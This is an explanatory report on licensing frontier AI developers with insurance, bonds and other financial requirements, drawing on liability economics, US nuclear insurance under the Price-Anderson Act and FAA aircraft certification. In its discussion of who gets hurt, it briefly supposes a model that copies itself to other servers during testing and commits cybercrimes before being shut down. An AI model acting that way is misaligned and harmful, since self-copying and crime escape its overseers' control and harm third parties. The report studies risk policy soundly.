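# Licensing frontier AI development with financial requirements for safety

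## What a license does and why money is added to it

Proposals to license frontier AI would require companies to get government permission before they train or release the most capable general-purpose AI models. Laws usually identify these companies, known as frontier developers, by their computing power, revenue or spending. A license carries conditions, and the government can suspend or revoke it if the holder breaks them. In some industries, one condition is that applicants prove in advance that they can pay for harm or cleanup, through insurance, a bond, a deposit or some other means. This proof is called financial assurance. Reactor operators and rocket companies already face such rules, and several writers want to extend them to AI.

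### Permission, registration, disclosure and liability

A license requires a company to get the government's approval before it proceeds. Governments also have milder tools. Under a registration rule, a company tells the government who it is and what it is doing, but doesn't have to wait for a reply. Under a disclosure duty, it must report or publish particular facts, such as test results or serious accidents. Under liability rules, the government doesn't intervene beforehand, but a victim can sue after suffering harm. Strict liability requires the company to pay for harm it caused even if it was careful, while negligence requires it to pay only if it was careless.

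*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) puts licensing at the strict end of a range that starts with voluntary certification and includes a supervisory authority with power to fine. The paper's contributors include staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. A fine punishes a breach that has already happened, while licensing requires a firm to get permission first, then report regularly and follow safety rules. The paper notes that licensing is common in air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking.

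An AI license could cover release, training, or both. A release license resembles the approval of a medicine. The argument for licensing training as well is that models can be stolen before release, that developers use new models internally and test them with small groups well before launch, and that some models never go on sale. A training license might require protection against theft and a risk assessment before each new training run. One precedent for control at this stage is the US Federal Select Agent Program, which covers dangerous pathogens and toxins. It requires most holders to "register", but it also subjects them to security checks and inspections, so the rule is stricter than that word suggests.

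In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues thought licensing was warranted only for the highest-risk AI activities, where other approaches looked inadequate. They worried that early rules would be based on a poor understanding of the technology and become hard to change, that regulators without expertise would fall under the industry's influence, and that compliance costs would favor the largest firms.

### Rules beforehand or lawsuits afterward

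The standard analysis of the choice between liability and regulation is *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1983, published as a journal article in 1984). Shavell identifies four factors. The first is who knows more about the risk. A company usually understands its own operations better than an official does, and liability lets it use that knowledge by choosing its own precautions and paying for the harm if it chooses badly. The second is whether the company could pay for the harm it might do. The third is the chance that nobody would sue, for instance because victims cannot trace the harm to its source. The fourth is administrative cost, which tends to favor liability because courts deal only with accidents that happen, while inspectors must also visit careful firms.

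Some features of frontier AI favor liability and others favor regulation. A developer knows its model better than any official, which favors liability. But Anderljung and colleagues stress that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly and go unnoticed, so even the developer may not know what its model can do. The victim of a cyberattack may never learn which model helped the attacker, and a large enough catastrophe could cost more than even a very rich developer owns.

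Shavell concluded that liability suits ordinary accidents, and that activities with significant hazards to health or the environment call for direct constraints. *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell 1984) explains why using both is generally better than using either alone. In the model, regulation falls short because the regulator lacks perfect information, and liability falls short because some injurers escape suit or cannot pay in full. Regulation constrains firms that the threat of a lawsuit would not deter, and liability encourages precautions that the regulator did not know to require.

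### The judgment-proof problem

The threat of damages weakens when a company is judgment-proof, meaning that it could not pay the full amount a court might award. Shavell (1986) gave the simplest case in *The Judgment Proof Problem*: someone with $30,000 treats an accident that causes $100,000 of damage the same as one that causes $30,000, because he loses everything he has either way.

Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, wrote the injurer's decision under strict liability as a choice of the level of care x that minimizes

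x + p(x) · min(y, h)

Here x is the cost of care, p(x) is the probability of harm, which falls as care rises, y is the injurer's assets, and h is the size of the harm. The socially optimal level of care minimizes x + p(x) · h. The two sums are equal when the injurer's assets are at least as large as the harm. When assets are smaller, the injurer ignores any harm above y.

Suppose a firm with $20 billion in assets has a project with a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm, and a $300 million precaution would halve that chance. The precaution is worthwhile for society because it avoids $500 million of expected harm (0.5% of $100 billion). But the firm can lose only $20 billion, so the precaution reduces its own expected loss by just $100 million (0.5% of $20 billion), and it declines to pay for it.

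The firm also has the wrong incentive when deciding whether to run the project at all. With the precaution, the project would cost society an expected $800 million: $300 million for the precaution and $500 million in remaining harm. The firm skips the precaution and expects to pay only $200 million. If the project is worth $500 million, the firm will run it even though society loses on net.

Two refinements strengthen the firm's incentive to take care, but not enough to make it take the precaution in the example. First, Shavell's formula treats care as effort. If care costs cash, victims can no longer collect the money spent on it, so care is slightly cheaper for a firm that an accident would bankrupt. In the example this raises the firm's saving from $100 million to $101.5 million. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, agrees with Shavell that the effect fades as accidents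 become less likely, so it helps little with rare catastrophes. Second, a negligence rule helps more, because a firm that takes proper care then owes nothing. If courts treated the $300 million precaution as proper care, the firm would weigh that cost against its whole expected loss of $200 million. It would still decline, but it would take the precaution if its assets passed $30 billion, compared with $60 billion under strict liability.

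Compulsory insurance can make a firm account, through its premium, for damages it could never have paid itself. Shavell showed that if the insurer can see how careful the firm is and prices the policy accordingly, the firm minimizes x + p(x) · z, where x is its spending on care, p(x) is the probability of an accident, and z is its assets plus its insurance cover.

Whether this works depends on the amount of cover. With $2 billion of cover, the firm and its insurer have $22 billion at stake between them, and the precaution saves the firm $110 million, hardly more than before. With $50 billion of cover, the stake is $70 billion and the saving is $350 million, so the firm buys the precaution. The firm's decision changes at $40 billion of cover. (Shavell counts the firm's assets after it has paid the premium, which lowers these savings by less than 1%.) A small compulsory policy may help a few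 victims, but it adds almost no safety against a loss of this size.

The required sum can also be too high. Shavell found that it should never exceed the possible harm, since firms would then spend too much on care, and that it should sometimes be lower, because a high requirement keeps out firms whose work is worth its risks. In his 1986 paper, he gives the example of a chemical plant that might cause losses of several million dollars but whose expected losses are only about $100,000. Requiring every operator to own $2 million would exclude some who are willing to pay the $100,000. An insurance requirement is less likely to exclude them than an asset rule, because the premium depends on the expected loss. He adds in the 2005 paper that a fair premium should not exclude firms that can borrow against future profits, in which case full cover is desirable as long as insurers can observe care.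 It is unclear whether lenders would make such loans to a young AI company.

The case for financial requirements also depends on who gets hurt. When the victims are the firm's own customers, Shavell thinks the requirements tend to do more harm than good, because buyers who know the danger will pay less for a dangerous product. Trout reaches a similar view and sees the most potential for insurance in rare, large accidents that harm third parties. His example for AI is a model that copies itself to other servers during testing and commits serious cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down.

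### Moral hazard

The $350 million figure assumed an insurer that can see what the firm does and sets the premium accordingly. Without that, insurance can make the firm less careful, because someone else will bear part of the loss. This effect is called moral hazard.

Suppose the same firm buys $50 billion of cover at a flat premium of 1%, or $500 million, which the precaution would not lower. The firm now has $19.5 billion left. A $100 billion accident would still wipe it out, so the precaution saves it half a percent of $19.5 billion, or $97.5 million, which is less than the $100 million it would have saved with no insurance. If the policy covered the full $100 billion, the firm would lose nothing in an accident, so the precaution would be worth nothing to it. More generally, Shavell proved in 1986 that injurers who must buy full cover from insurers that cannot observe them take no care.

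A flat premium can still discourage a bad project, even if the insurer can't see how safe the project is. The firm with $50 billion of cover expects to pay about $695 million in total, so it drops the project worth $500 million. But the flat premium doesn't make the remaining projects safer.

Shavell argued that insurers can check equipment cheaply but conduct only with difficulty. He imagined an electric utility worth $200 million that must carry a $1 billion policy on its nuclear plant. The utility might skimp on inspections and operator training wherever this would not affect its premium. Without insurance, it could lose its whole $200 million by neglecting them. Much of what makes AI development safe or unsafe is presumably conduct of this sort, such as how thoroughly staff test a model and what they do with a worrying result.

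Insurers do have tools against moral hazard. Trout, who works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, lists deductibles that leave part of each loss with the customer, premiums set firm by firm, monitoring, safety standards as a condition of cover, and refusal to pay when the customer has broken the terms. Some insurers also fund safety research. But he also reports critics' evidence that insurers have underpriced risks to win market share, and that some have encouraged customers to comply superficially or hide information. He asks whether an insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh the carelessness that its cover encourages, and he treats the answer as varying by industry. Where insurers can observe little of what firms do, Shavell's model gives some support to the older and cruder remedy of requiring firms to hold assets of their own, since this does not make firms that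 meet the requirement less careful.

### The financial instruments

Insurance is only one way to add a financial requirement to a license. The instruments below differ in whose money is at risk and how early the loss occurs.

| Instrument | Who loses money | When | Behavior it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability insurance | The developer pays premiums; the insurer pays claims up to the policy limit, the most it has agreed to pay | Premiums throughout; claims after harm | Whether to start a project; also care, if the premium depends on it |
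| Surety bond or deposit | The developer; with a bond, a third party pays the government first and then recovers the money from the developer | When the developer fails to meet an obligation | Completion of duties fixed in advance, such as cleanup |
| Retrospective premium | Every member of the industry | After one member has an accident above a set size | How closely firms watch one another's safety |
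| Catastrophe bond | Investors, who earn interest but forfeit some or all of their money | When a defined disaster occurs | The developer's care, if safer firms pay less interest; otherwise little |
| Regulatory fee | The developer | Before or during the activity, whether or not harm follows | How much risky activity the firm takes on, if the fee rises with risk |
| Tradeable reward | Nobody pays a penalty; a firm that fails to qualify goes without something it could have used or sold | After the developer has done the rewarded work | Investment in safety work that customers do not pay for |

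A fee can reach a judgment-proof firm because the government collects it while the firm still has money. Economists have recommended charges on harmful activities since the work of A. C. Pigou, but Shavell observes in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability* that governments make limited use of them, and that many harms covered by liability, from crane accidents to car collisions, are not taxed. To set a fee that tracks risk, an official must estimate the risk, which requires knowledge the official may lack. A flat fee pays for the regulator's staff but does not make the developer more careful.

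The retrospective premium, which the Price-Anderson Act applies to American nuclear plants, has the opposite timing. Firms pay little until an accident happens, and then all of them pay, including those that were careful.

### Proof of funds as a condition of entry

A judgment-proof firm has little reason to buy insurance voluntarily. If Shavell's injurer with $30,000 buys $100,000 of cover, 70% of his premium goes toward damages he would never have had to pay. The invented AI firm would do even worse by paying $500 million for its $50 billion policy. After a $100 billion accident, the insurer would pay the victims and the firm would still lose everything. People who dislike risk may insure anyway if they have enough to protect, but in Shavell's model an injurer who cares only about average gains and losses buys no cover at all.

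The law therefore has to compel firms to buy insurance, and a duty backed only by a fine is weak. A firm that ignored the duty and then caused a disaster would have to pay the fine from assets already too small to cover the damages. Owners can also move assets beyond a court's reach before anyone sues. Under a license, a firm must prove it has the funds before it gets permission to operate, and if its policy lapses, the regulator can suspend the license while the firm is still solvent and has a business to lose. Shavell describes this as the usual form of compulsory insurance, used for driving and the transport of hazardous waste. Before taking part, a person or firm must show that cover and assets together reach a stated sum.

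A license is not enough without a financial requirement. Shavell pointed out in 1986 that a firm under safety regulation only has to follow the rules, and pays nothing for the expected harm that remains. Suppose the regulator knows about the $300 million precaution and makes it a condition of the license. If the firm complies, its expected cost is $400 million, with $300 million for the precaution and $100 million for the 0.5% chance of losing its $20 billion. The project is worth $500 million to the firm, so it goes ahead, even though the expected cost to society is $800 million. If the license also requires $50 billion of cover, at a premium that reflects the risk, the firm's expected cost rises to $650 million and it abandons the project.

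## Nuclear power plants and their shared insurance

Every commercial reactor in the United States needs a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). As a condition of that license, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires a plant's owner to insure its own site and to promise to pay part of the damages if another owner's reactor has a serious accident. In return, the Act caps the industry's liability.

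### What a reactor license requires

A company can apply for a reactor's construction permit and operating license separately, or for a combined license that covers both. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) notes that the NRC's latest hearing rules allow a faster schedule for a combined application based on a design the agency has already certified.

Much of the evidence concerns how the reactor could fail. In a probabilistic risk assessment, engineers trace sequences of equipment failures, operator errors, fires and earthquakes, and estimate how often each would damage the reactor core. Applicants must also weigh the costs and benefits of extra features that would limit a severe accident, and explain why they left any out. A draft report to Congress describes these requirements, and Hanson (2021), then the NRC's chairman, approved it with edits in *Response Sheet*. NRC staff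 check the application, a committee of outside experts advises on safety, and opponents can contest the license at a hearing.

The NRC inspects each plant for as long as it runs, using resident inspectors stationed there. It grades each finding by how much it raises the risk of an accident, using its own risk model of every reactor. In 2019, inspectors recorded 422 findings, and the NRC rated more than 99% of them as having very low significance. The Hanson draft treats such results as a sign that the plants are safe, though the NRC is also grading its own oversight when it rates the findings.

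The NRC can order an unsafe plant to shut down, which immediately cuts off the plant's revenue. In 1987 it ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty.

Owners must also show how they will pay to dismantle the plant when it closes. Most build up a trust fund while the plant is earning money. The NRC also accepts guarantees from a parent company, or from the license holder itself if it is financially strong. A guarantee is riskier for the public than a trust fund, because a company may be closing a plant because it is short of money. Dismantling is certain, and engineers can estimate its cost decades ahead, so it is much easier to fund than an accident. The fund protects taxpayers from having to pay to dismantle an abandoned plant, but gives the owner little reason to run the plant more safely.

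### The layers of the Price-Anderson Act

In the 1950s, utilities were wary of building reactors because one accident could ruin them, and insurers were reluctant to cover that risk. According to the Hanson draft, insurers had never offered any other American industry more than $15 million of cover. They formed a pool that offered the nuclear industry $60 million, and Congress limited that industry's liability.

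The insurers' pool, now called American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), still provides the first layer. Each site must carry $500 million of liability insurance, regardless of how many reactors it has. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the average premium for a site with one reactor at about $1.1 million in 2025.

The second layer is a retrospective premium. If damages exceed $500 million, the owners of all 95 participating reactors share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. If that falls short, they can owe another 5%, which raises the maximum to $165.9 million per reactor. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) calculates that the two layers together provide about $16.3 billion. No owner has to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in one year, which protects the owners' finances but can delay compensation to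 victims.

The industry's liability ends there. Congress has committed to consider further relief, but the Act does not specify where the money would come from.

After a severe release of radiation, plant owners must waive most of their legal defenses, so victims do not have to prove that anyone was careless. The site's policy also covers anyone else who contributed to the accident, such as the maker of a faulty valve. Victims can therefore claim from one source, and suppliers do not need their own nuclear insurance. Ordinary property and liability policies in the United States exclude nuclear accidents.

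Suppose an accident at one reactor causes $10 billion of damage to the public. ANI pays the first $500 million. The remaining $9.5 billion comes to $100 million for each of the 95 reactors. The annual limit lets the owners spread this over five years. A $90 billion accident would exhaust both layers.

| Who pays | $10 billion accident | $90 billion accident |
|---|---|---|
| ANI, under the site's policy | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
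| Owners of all 95 reactors | $9.5 billion ($100 million per reactor) | About $15.8 billion ($165.9 million per reactor) |
| Congress, if it chooses to, or else the victims | Nothing | About $73.7 billion |

The larger figure is plausible. The Congressional Research Service cites media reports that public damages from the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan exceeded $90 billion. Three reactors released radiation there. In the United States, each release would trigger its own round of retrospective premiums, so the limit for such a disaster would be $47.8 billion, still only about half the damage.

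Size thresholds produce some odd results. A plant with six reactors of 120 megawatts each counts as one reactor and would owe a single retrospective premium of up to $165.9 million, but a plant with six reactors of 77 megawatts each would owe none, because the second layer applies only to reactors of at least 100 megawatts. After an accident at the second plant, the public could claim at most $560 million, and the federal government would pay whatever part of that the plant's smaller insurance policy did not.

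The second layer also depends on owners being able to pay years after the accident. *Nuclear Regulation*, a 2004 review by Congress's audit office, the GAO, examined the insurance rules for plants owned by limited liability companies, whose parent firms are not automatically responsible for their debts. According to the Hanson draft, ANI would advance money if an owner defaulted, but only up to $30 million for one accident. That would cover one reactor's payments for little more than a year.

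### Three Mile Island

The system's largest test came in 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Insurers had $140 million of liability cover available. They advanced living expenses to families who had evacuated and reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. They later settled a class action over economic losses. The last lawsuit ended in 2003, and the NRC puts the total for claims and legal costs at about $71 million. No accident, including this one, has reached the second layer.

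The damage to the plant itself cost far more. ProgramBusiness' *III Insurance for Nuclear Accidents* reports that insurers paid the operator $300 million under its property policy, while the cleanup cost roughly $1 billion. The NRC concluded that an owner might not be able to afford to make a wrecked reactor safe. It now requires at least $1.06 billion of property insurance at each site to pay for stabilizing and decontaminating the reactor. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual owned by the plant owners who buy its policies, is the only company that provides this cover.

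The industry responded to the accident by founding its own inspectorate, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The Price-Anderson Act gives owners a financial reason to support it, because each owner pays as much toward public damages from an accident at another company's reactor as from one at its own. In the hypothetical $10 billion accident, every owner pays $100 million, including the owner of the failed reactor. If that owner could have halved the damage by taking more care, it would have saved the public $5 billion but itself only about $53 million. The loss of its own plant gives it a further reason to be careful.

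### What insurers and INPO do about safety

Insurers normally set prices from past losses, but nuclear accidents are too rare for that, so ANI relies on its underwriters' judgment. The Hanson draft, which draws heavily on ANI material, lists the factors they consider: the reactor's type, size, containment strength, and operating record, and the population and property nearby. ANI compares each reactor's operating record with those of other reactors and applies a credit or a charge, known as the engineering rating factor.

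Size and location usually affect the premium most, and an owner cannot change either once the plant is built. If a good record cut the average premium by 20%, the owner would save $220,000 a year and need 45 years to recover the cost of a $10 million safety improvement. ANI also refunds up to 75% of premiums when the whole industry has had few losses, so careful owners share that reward with careless ones. The second layer does not adjust for safety. In 2019 its standing charge was $30,000 per reactor, and after an accident owners would owe an equal amount for each reactor.

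Prices have also changed little after accidents. They rose only modestly after Three Mile Island. After Fukushima, one insurer left the pool, but ANI's premiums did not change. ANI presents its steady prices and cover as a strength. They keep insurance available to plants that are legally required to have it, but they also mean that an owner can learn little about its own risk from its premium.

Inspections probably matter more. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, describes regular visits by ANI's specialized engineers, who share their reports and recommendations with plant owners. NEIL requires its members to belong to INPO, which inspects plants and spreads good practice among them. INPO cannot revoke a license, but it can report problems to the NRC, which can. When managers at one utility ignored warnings, INPO sent the warnings to the company's board and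 the NRC, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

Trout cites researchers who found INPO very effective. Their evidence comes mainly from case studies. The NRC, the insurers and INPO also all began demanding more after the same accident, so it is hard to tell how much each one improved safety. INPO had unusual advantages. Utilities at the time mostly served separate territories, so they could share what they learned without helping a competitor. They also knew that the NRC would probably step in if INPO failed.

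### Is the liability cap a subsidy?

Critics of the Price-Anderson Act argue that the cap lets the industry avoid the cost of its worst accidents, which distorts the energy market. Supporters answer that the Act guarantees victims a source of money, whereas ordinary lawsuits might pay them slowly or not at all. The nuclear industry still regards the cap as essential for building new reactors, according to the Congressional Research Service.

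Estimates of the subsidy depend mostly on the assumed chance of a disaster. The $90 billion accident left $73.7 billion unpaid. If such an accident happens once in a million years of reactor operation, the cap is worth about $74,000 per reactor each year. If it happens once in 10,000 years, the cap is worth about $7.4 million, nearly seven times the average premium. The historical record is too short to show which figure is closer, and engineering models don't resolve the question either. In one NRC program, estimates of how often the core would be damaged differed between American plants by several orders of magnitude. Core damage also doesn't always harm the public much, as Three Mile Island showed.

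The size of the subsidy also depends on what would happen without the Act. A company with $5 billion in assets could not pay for a $90 billion accident under any law, so the $16.3 billion cap does not save it the remaining $73.7 billion. Its victims might do better under Price-Anderson, since they can collect up to the cap from the whole industry. An economist who compares the Act with unlimited liability for a company that can always pay will therefore find a larger subsidy than one who allows for bankruptcy.

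The Act makes far more money available to victims than one owner might have. But even if the subsidy is small, splitting the bill equally weakens each owner's financial reason to prevent harm to the public. The NRC has to make up for this with inspections and its power to shut plants.

### How much licensing slows construction

*US nuclear regulator's overhaul of rules to run well into 2027* (Murphy, 2026) reports that approvals for new nuclear facilities used to take several years. Licensing can make plants more expensive to build, because a long review adds staff and interest costs and a new rule can force a builder to redo finished work. But this effect is hard to isolate, because plants also run over budget from poor management, design changes and shortages of skilled labor, and an expensive project often has several of these problems at once.

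The newest large American reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, received their licenses in 2012 and entered service in 2023 and 2024, years behind schedule. Waiting for a license could not have caused those delays, although inspections and license changes during construction may have added to them.

Applicants can also slow a review. The NRC planned to finish a fast review of a uranium enrichment plant by April 2027. The applicant, Orano, answered only about half of the agency's questions on time, and The Vanguard USA's *NRC Pushes Orano Project Ike Review to June 2027* (2026) reports that the estimated finish is now June. Orano says this will not delay the plant, which it expects to begin enriching uranium in 2031.

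In May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to make licensing decisions faster. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), the order sets an 18-month deadline for decisions on licenses to build and run reactors, and gives the NRC 18 months to rewrite its regulations.

That second deadline fell on November 23, 2026. In March, NRC officials said they were on target to meet it, according to Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026). By May, the agency had finished 5 of 27 planned rules. It published its main overhaul of reactor licensing in September, still as a proposal. That month its chairman, Ho Nieh, told Murphy that the work would run well into 2027.

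In October, the NRC finalized schedules of 18, 12 or 6 months for contested hearings, depending on their complexity. Earlier hearings often took years. The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026) explains that a hearing will now start soon after the NRC accepts an objection for argument, instead of after staff finish their technical review. Another finalized rule lets companies reuse test data from reactors that the energy and defense departments have authorized.

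The NRC (2026) also reports that in the order's first year it gave the company TerraPower the first construction permit for a commercial advanced reactor in decades, approved the restart of the closed Palisades plant, and renewed the licenses of 18 reactors. It finished one renewal in under 12 months, its fastest ever. The order does not fully explain these decisions, since Congress had already passed a law in 2024 to speed up licensing, and TerraPower applied that same year.

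It is too early to know how the changes will affect safety. The NRC has lost experienced staff, and the White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more full-time positions. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* quotes NRC commissioner Bradley Crowell warning that "interns and fellows" will replace the agency's most senior people. The NRC has also narrowed the role of its outside safety committee, which will no longer automatically review license renewals. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) puts the expected savings at less than $400,000 a year, which is small compared with the cost of a reactor.

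The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a think tank, argues that the order compromised the NRC's independence, partly because the agency must now submit new regulations to the White House for approval. Nieh rejects this and says the NRC will spend more than 18 months on an application if safety requires it. Because serious accidents are rare, a decline in the quality of reviews could go unnoticed for many years.

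### Trout's plan for AI

Trout wants to apply the Price-Anderson approach to what he calls Critical AI Occurrences, events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. A law might define them by the amount of damage, the kind of technical failure, or whether the event involved weapons of mass destruction or critical infrastructure. His plan has four parts:

- **Strict liability.** This would cover harm to third parties. A frontier developer could still object that a victim had wrongfully caused the event or failed to limit the damage.
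- **Exclusive liability.** The developer alone would be liable, and the businesses using its model would not. This would reduce litigation and let insurers concentrate their cover on one policyholder.
- **A cap.** The limit would be well above what developers could pay themselves, but low enough for insurance to be affordable.
- **Compulsory insurance.** Developers would have to carry cover for this liability.

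Trout suggests that a cap much above $200 billion would do little to increase care and would mainly reduce the amount of AI development. The invented firm in the previous section partly fits this view. It buys its $300 million precaution once it and its insurer have more than $60 billion at stake, and a higher cap would not change that decision. But if a more expensive precaution were available, a higher cap could still lead the firm to buy it.

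Trout argues that compulsory insurance would counter developers' overconfidence. The developer that most underestimates the danger may spend the least on safety, move fastest and win the market. A premium would make that developer pay now, based on an insurer's estimate of the risk instead of its own. Trout also argues that a mandate would stop safer firms from dropping out of the insurance pool and leaving only the riskiest behind.

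Trout expects insurers to pool AI risks, as they did for nuclear power, because the losses would be too large for one company. A pool without competitors would have good reason to pay for safety research and lobby for stricter rules, since no rival insurer would share the benefits. Officials could prevent it from overcharging by regulating premiums, or they could encourage developers to form a mutual like Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL). He later developed this into a more detailed design for an insurance mandate.

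The nuclear record supports parts of this plan. Insurers covered a new technology with almost no loss data, and they inspect the plants. The record offers less support for Trout's suggestion that insurers could regulate AI more effectively than public institutions currently can. Nuclear insurers work alongside an agency that has its own risk model of every reactor and its own inspectors on site, and their premiums are a weak indicator of how safely an owner behaves. Trout himself says insurance cannot fully replace regulation.

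The amounts also differ greatly. After nearly seventy years, private insurers offer $500 million per nuclear site, 1/400 of the $200 billion Trout mentions. The retrospective premium raises much more, but only because 95 reactors share it. Five AI developers would each have to pay $3 billion to raise the same $15 billion, and $40 billion to raise $200 billion.

Reactors are also easier to assess than frontier AI models. The fuel in the core limits how much radioactive material can escape, and engineers understand how it might escape. A reactor stays in one place, so ANI can count the people and buildings around it. Frontier AI developers can't yet list with similar confidence the ways their models might cause a catastrophe, and a model can do harm anywhere with an internet connection.

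The greatest difference between reactors and AI models may be that software can be copied. The NRC can stop a reactor by shutting it down, but suspending an AI developer's license will not stop thieves from using a copy of the model they have already taken. Copying also makes a liability cap harder to write. American law would treat radiation releases from three reactors at one site as three accidents, each with its own round of premiums. If the same flaw in thousands of copies of a model caused damage in many countries, the amount the developer owed would depend on whether the law counted one occurrence or thousands, so lawmakers would need to decide that in advance.

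## Aircraft certificates and insured rocket launches

Aviation regulators also oversee a product made in many copies, so a flaw in one design can end up in thousands of aircraft. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) separately approves the design, the factory, each finished aircraft and the airline. The FAA also licenses commercial rocket launches and calculates how much insurance each launch operator must have.

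### The approvals behind an airline flight

| Approval | What the FAA checks | What it can do about a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Type certificate, for the design | Whether analysis, ground tests and flight tests show that the design meets safety standards | Order changes to every aircraft of that type, or suspend the certificate |
| Production certificate, for the factory | Whether the quality system can turn out aircraft that match the approved design | Limit or stop production |
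| Airworthiness certificate, for each aircraft | Whether that aircraft matches the design and is safe to fly | Ground the aircraft |
| Air carrier certificate, for the airline | Pilot training, maintenance, management and operating procedures | Suspend or revoke the airline's right to operate |

A manufacturer that changes an approved design can apply to amend its type certificate instead of applying for a new one, and the unchanged parts often need to meet only older standards. Boeing's 737 MAX entered service in 2017 on an amended version of a certificate first issued in the 1960s.

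The FAA seldom has to revoke a certificate. More often it issues an airworthiness directive, which orders the owners of affected aircraft to inspect or repair them by a deadline. In an emergency it can ground a whole fleet at once. A company that loses a certificate can appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board, the agency that investigates accidents.

For software, the FAA relies heavily on documents. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes DO-178C, a standard under which developers record each stage of the software's life so that authorities can trace and audit the work. It recommends similar records for frontier AI, and argues that the aviation rules have helped innovation by reducing uncertainty about liability. That claim is hard to test, because no comparable airliner industry operates without such rules.

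The Department of Transportation, the FAA's parent agency, separately requires airlines to carry liability insurance. For a large aircraft, an airline needs at least $20 million per accident to cover people and property outside the plane, plus $300,000 for each of three-quarters of the seats to cover passengers. A 180-seat aircraft requires $40.5 million for passengers and $60.5 million in all. Big airlines usually buy far more than this, so the minimum mostly affects small ones.

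This duty falls on the airline. No similar federal rule requires manufacturers to insure against design flaws, although victims can sue them. An AI law that copied this arrangement would require the businesses that use a model, but not its developer, to buy insurance, even though the developer is better placed to fix the model. Trout's plan instead puts all the liability on the developer.

### Delegation and the Boeing 737 MAX

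The FAA does not have enough engineers to check every part of every new aircraft, so the law allows it to delegate. Under a program called Organization Designation Authorization, a manufacturer's own employees certify on the FAA's behalf that parts of a design meet the rules. These employees know the design well, an advantage that Shavell's analysis would predict. But they work for the company whose product they are judging. Congressional investigators found a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39% of such employees said they had perceived undue pressure.

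The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted farther forward, which tended to push its nose up in some maneuvers. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose back down by moving part of the tail. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor failed, the software could push the nose down repeatedly.

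The first version of MCAS could move the tail surface by 0.6 degrees, and only at high speed. Boeing later raised this to 2.5 degrees and extended it to low speeds, but did not give the FAA a complete, updated safety assessment. The FAA group that decides on pilot training did not know about the expansion when it agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Boeing had a financial reason to keep training requirements light, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training for the MAX.

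Boeing's safety analysis also assumed that pilots would recognize an MCAS failure and respond within about four seconds. In a 2012 simulator session, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds and called the result catastrophic. According to the congressional investigation, several Boeing employees with delegated authority knew about this and did not tell the FAA. The FAA, which had delegated much of the certification work, did not test the assumption itself.

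In October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered the MCAS flight-control software on a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX in Indonesia. The plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA then estimated that the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing did not fix the software. It warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in similar circumstances, killing 157. Most other countries grounded the MAX before the FAA did, and the aircraft did not carry passengers in the United States again until the end of 2020.

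Common estimates put the direct cost to Boeing at about $20 billion. This included a 2021 settlement of $2.5 billion with the Justice Department, in which Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. A jury later acquitted one of the pilots of fraud. Boeing was rich enough to pay, so the judgment-proof problem does not explain what went wrong. The people making the decisions either underestimated the danger or cared more about the schedule, and the threat of enormous losses did not change their decisions in time.

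Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information, including details of any system that can act on the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must approve each employee who certifies work on its behalf, and managers who interfere with those employees face penalties. The law also restricts the FAA from delegating certification of new or critical design features until it has checked the assumptions behind them, including how pilots will react.

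Delegation continued under the law. In 2024, an expert panel created by the law reported that Boeing employees doing delegated work could still face retaliation for raising concerns. In 2025, the FAA renewed Boeing's authorization for three years. It also let the company resume issuing some airworthiness certificates for finished aircraft, a power it had withdrawn for the 737 MAX in 2019 and the 787 in 2022. Boeing and FAA inspectors were to issue the certificates in alternating weeks.

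An AI regulator would face the same pressure to delegate, since most of the people who understand frontier models work for the developers. Delegation is safest for routine questions with agreed tests, such as whether a metal part can bear a given load, but few questions about frontier AI are like that yet. If the regulator followed the 2020 law and reviewed every new or critical feature itself, it might have little left to delegate. Private verifiers could do some of the work, but they would face a similar conflict of interest if developers chose and paid them.

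### Launch licenses

A company needs an FAA license to launch a rocket from the United States, and American companies also need one to launch abroad. The Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Space Launch and Reentry Regulations* (2025) describes five licensing reviews, which cover public safety, national security and foreign policy, the payload, the environment, and the company's ability to pay for an accident. The safety review concerns danger to the public, and the FAA does not try to ensure that the mission succeeds.

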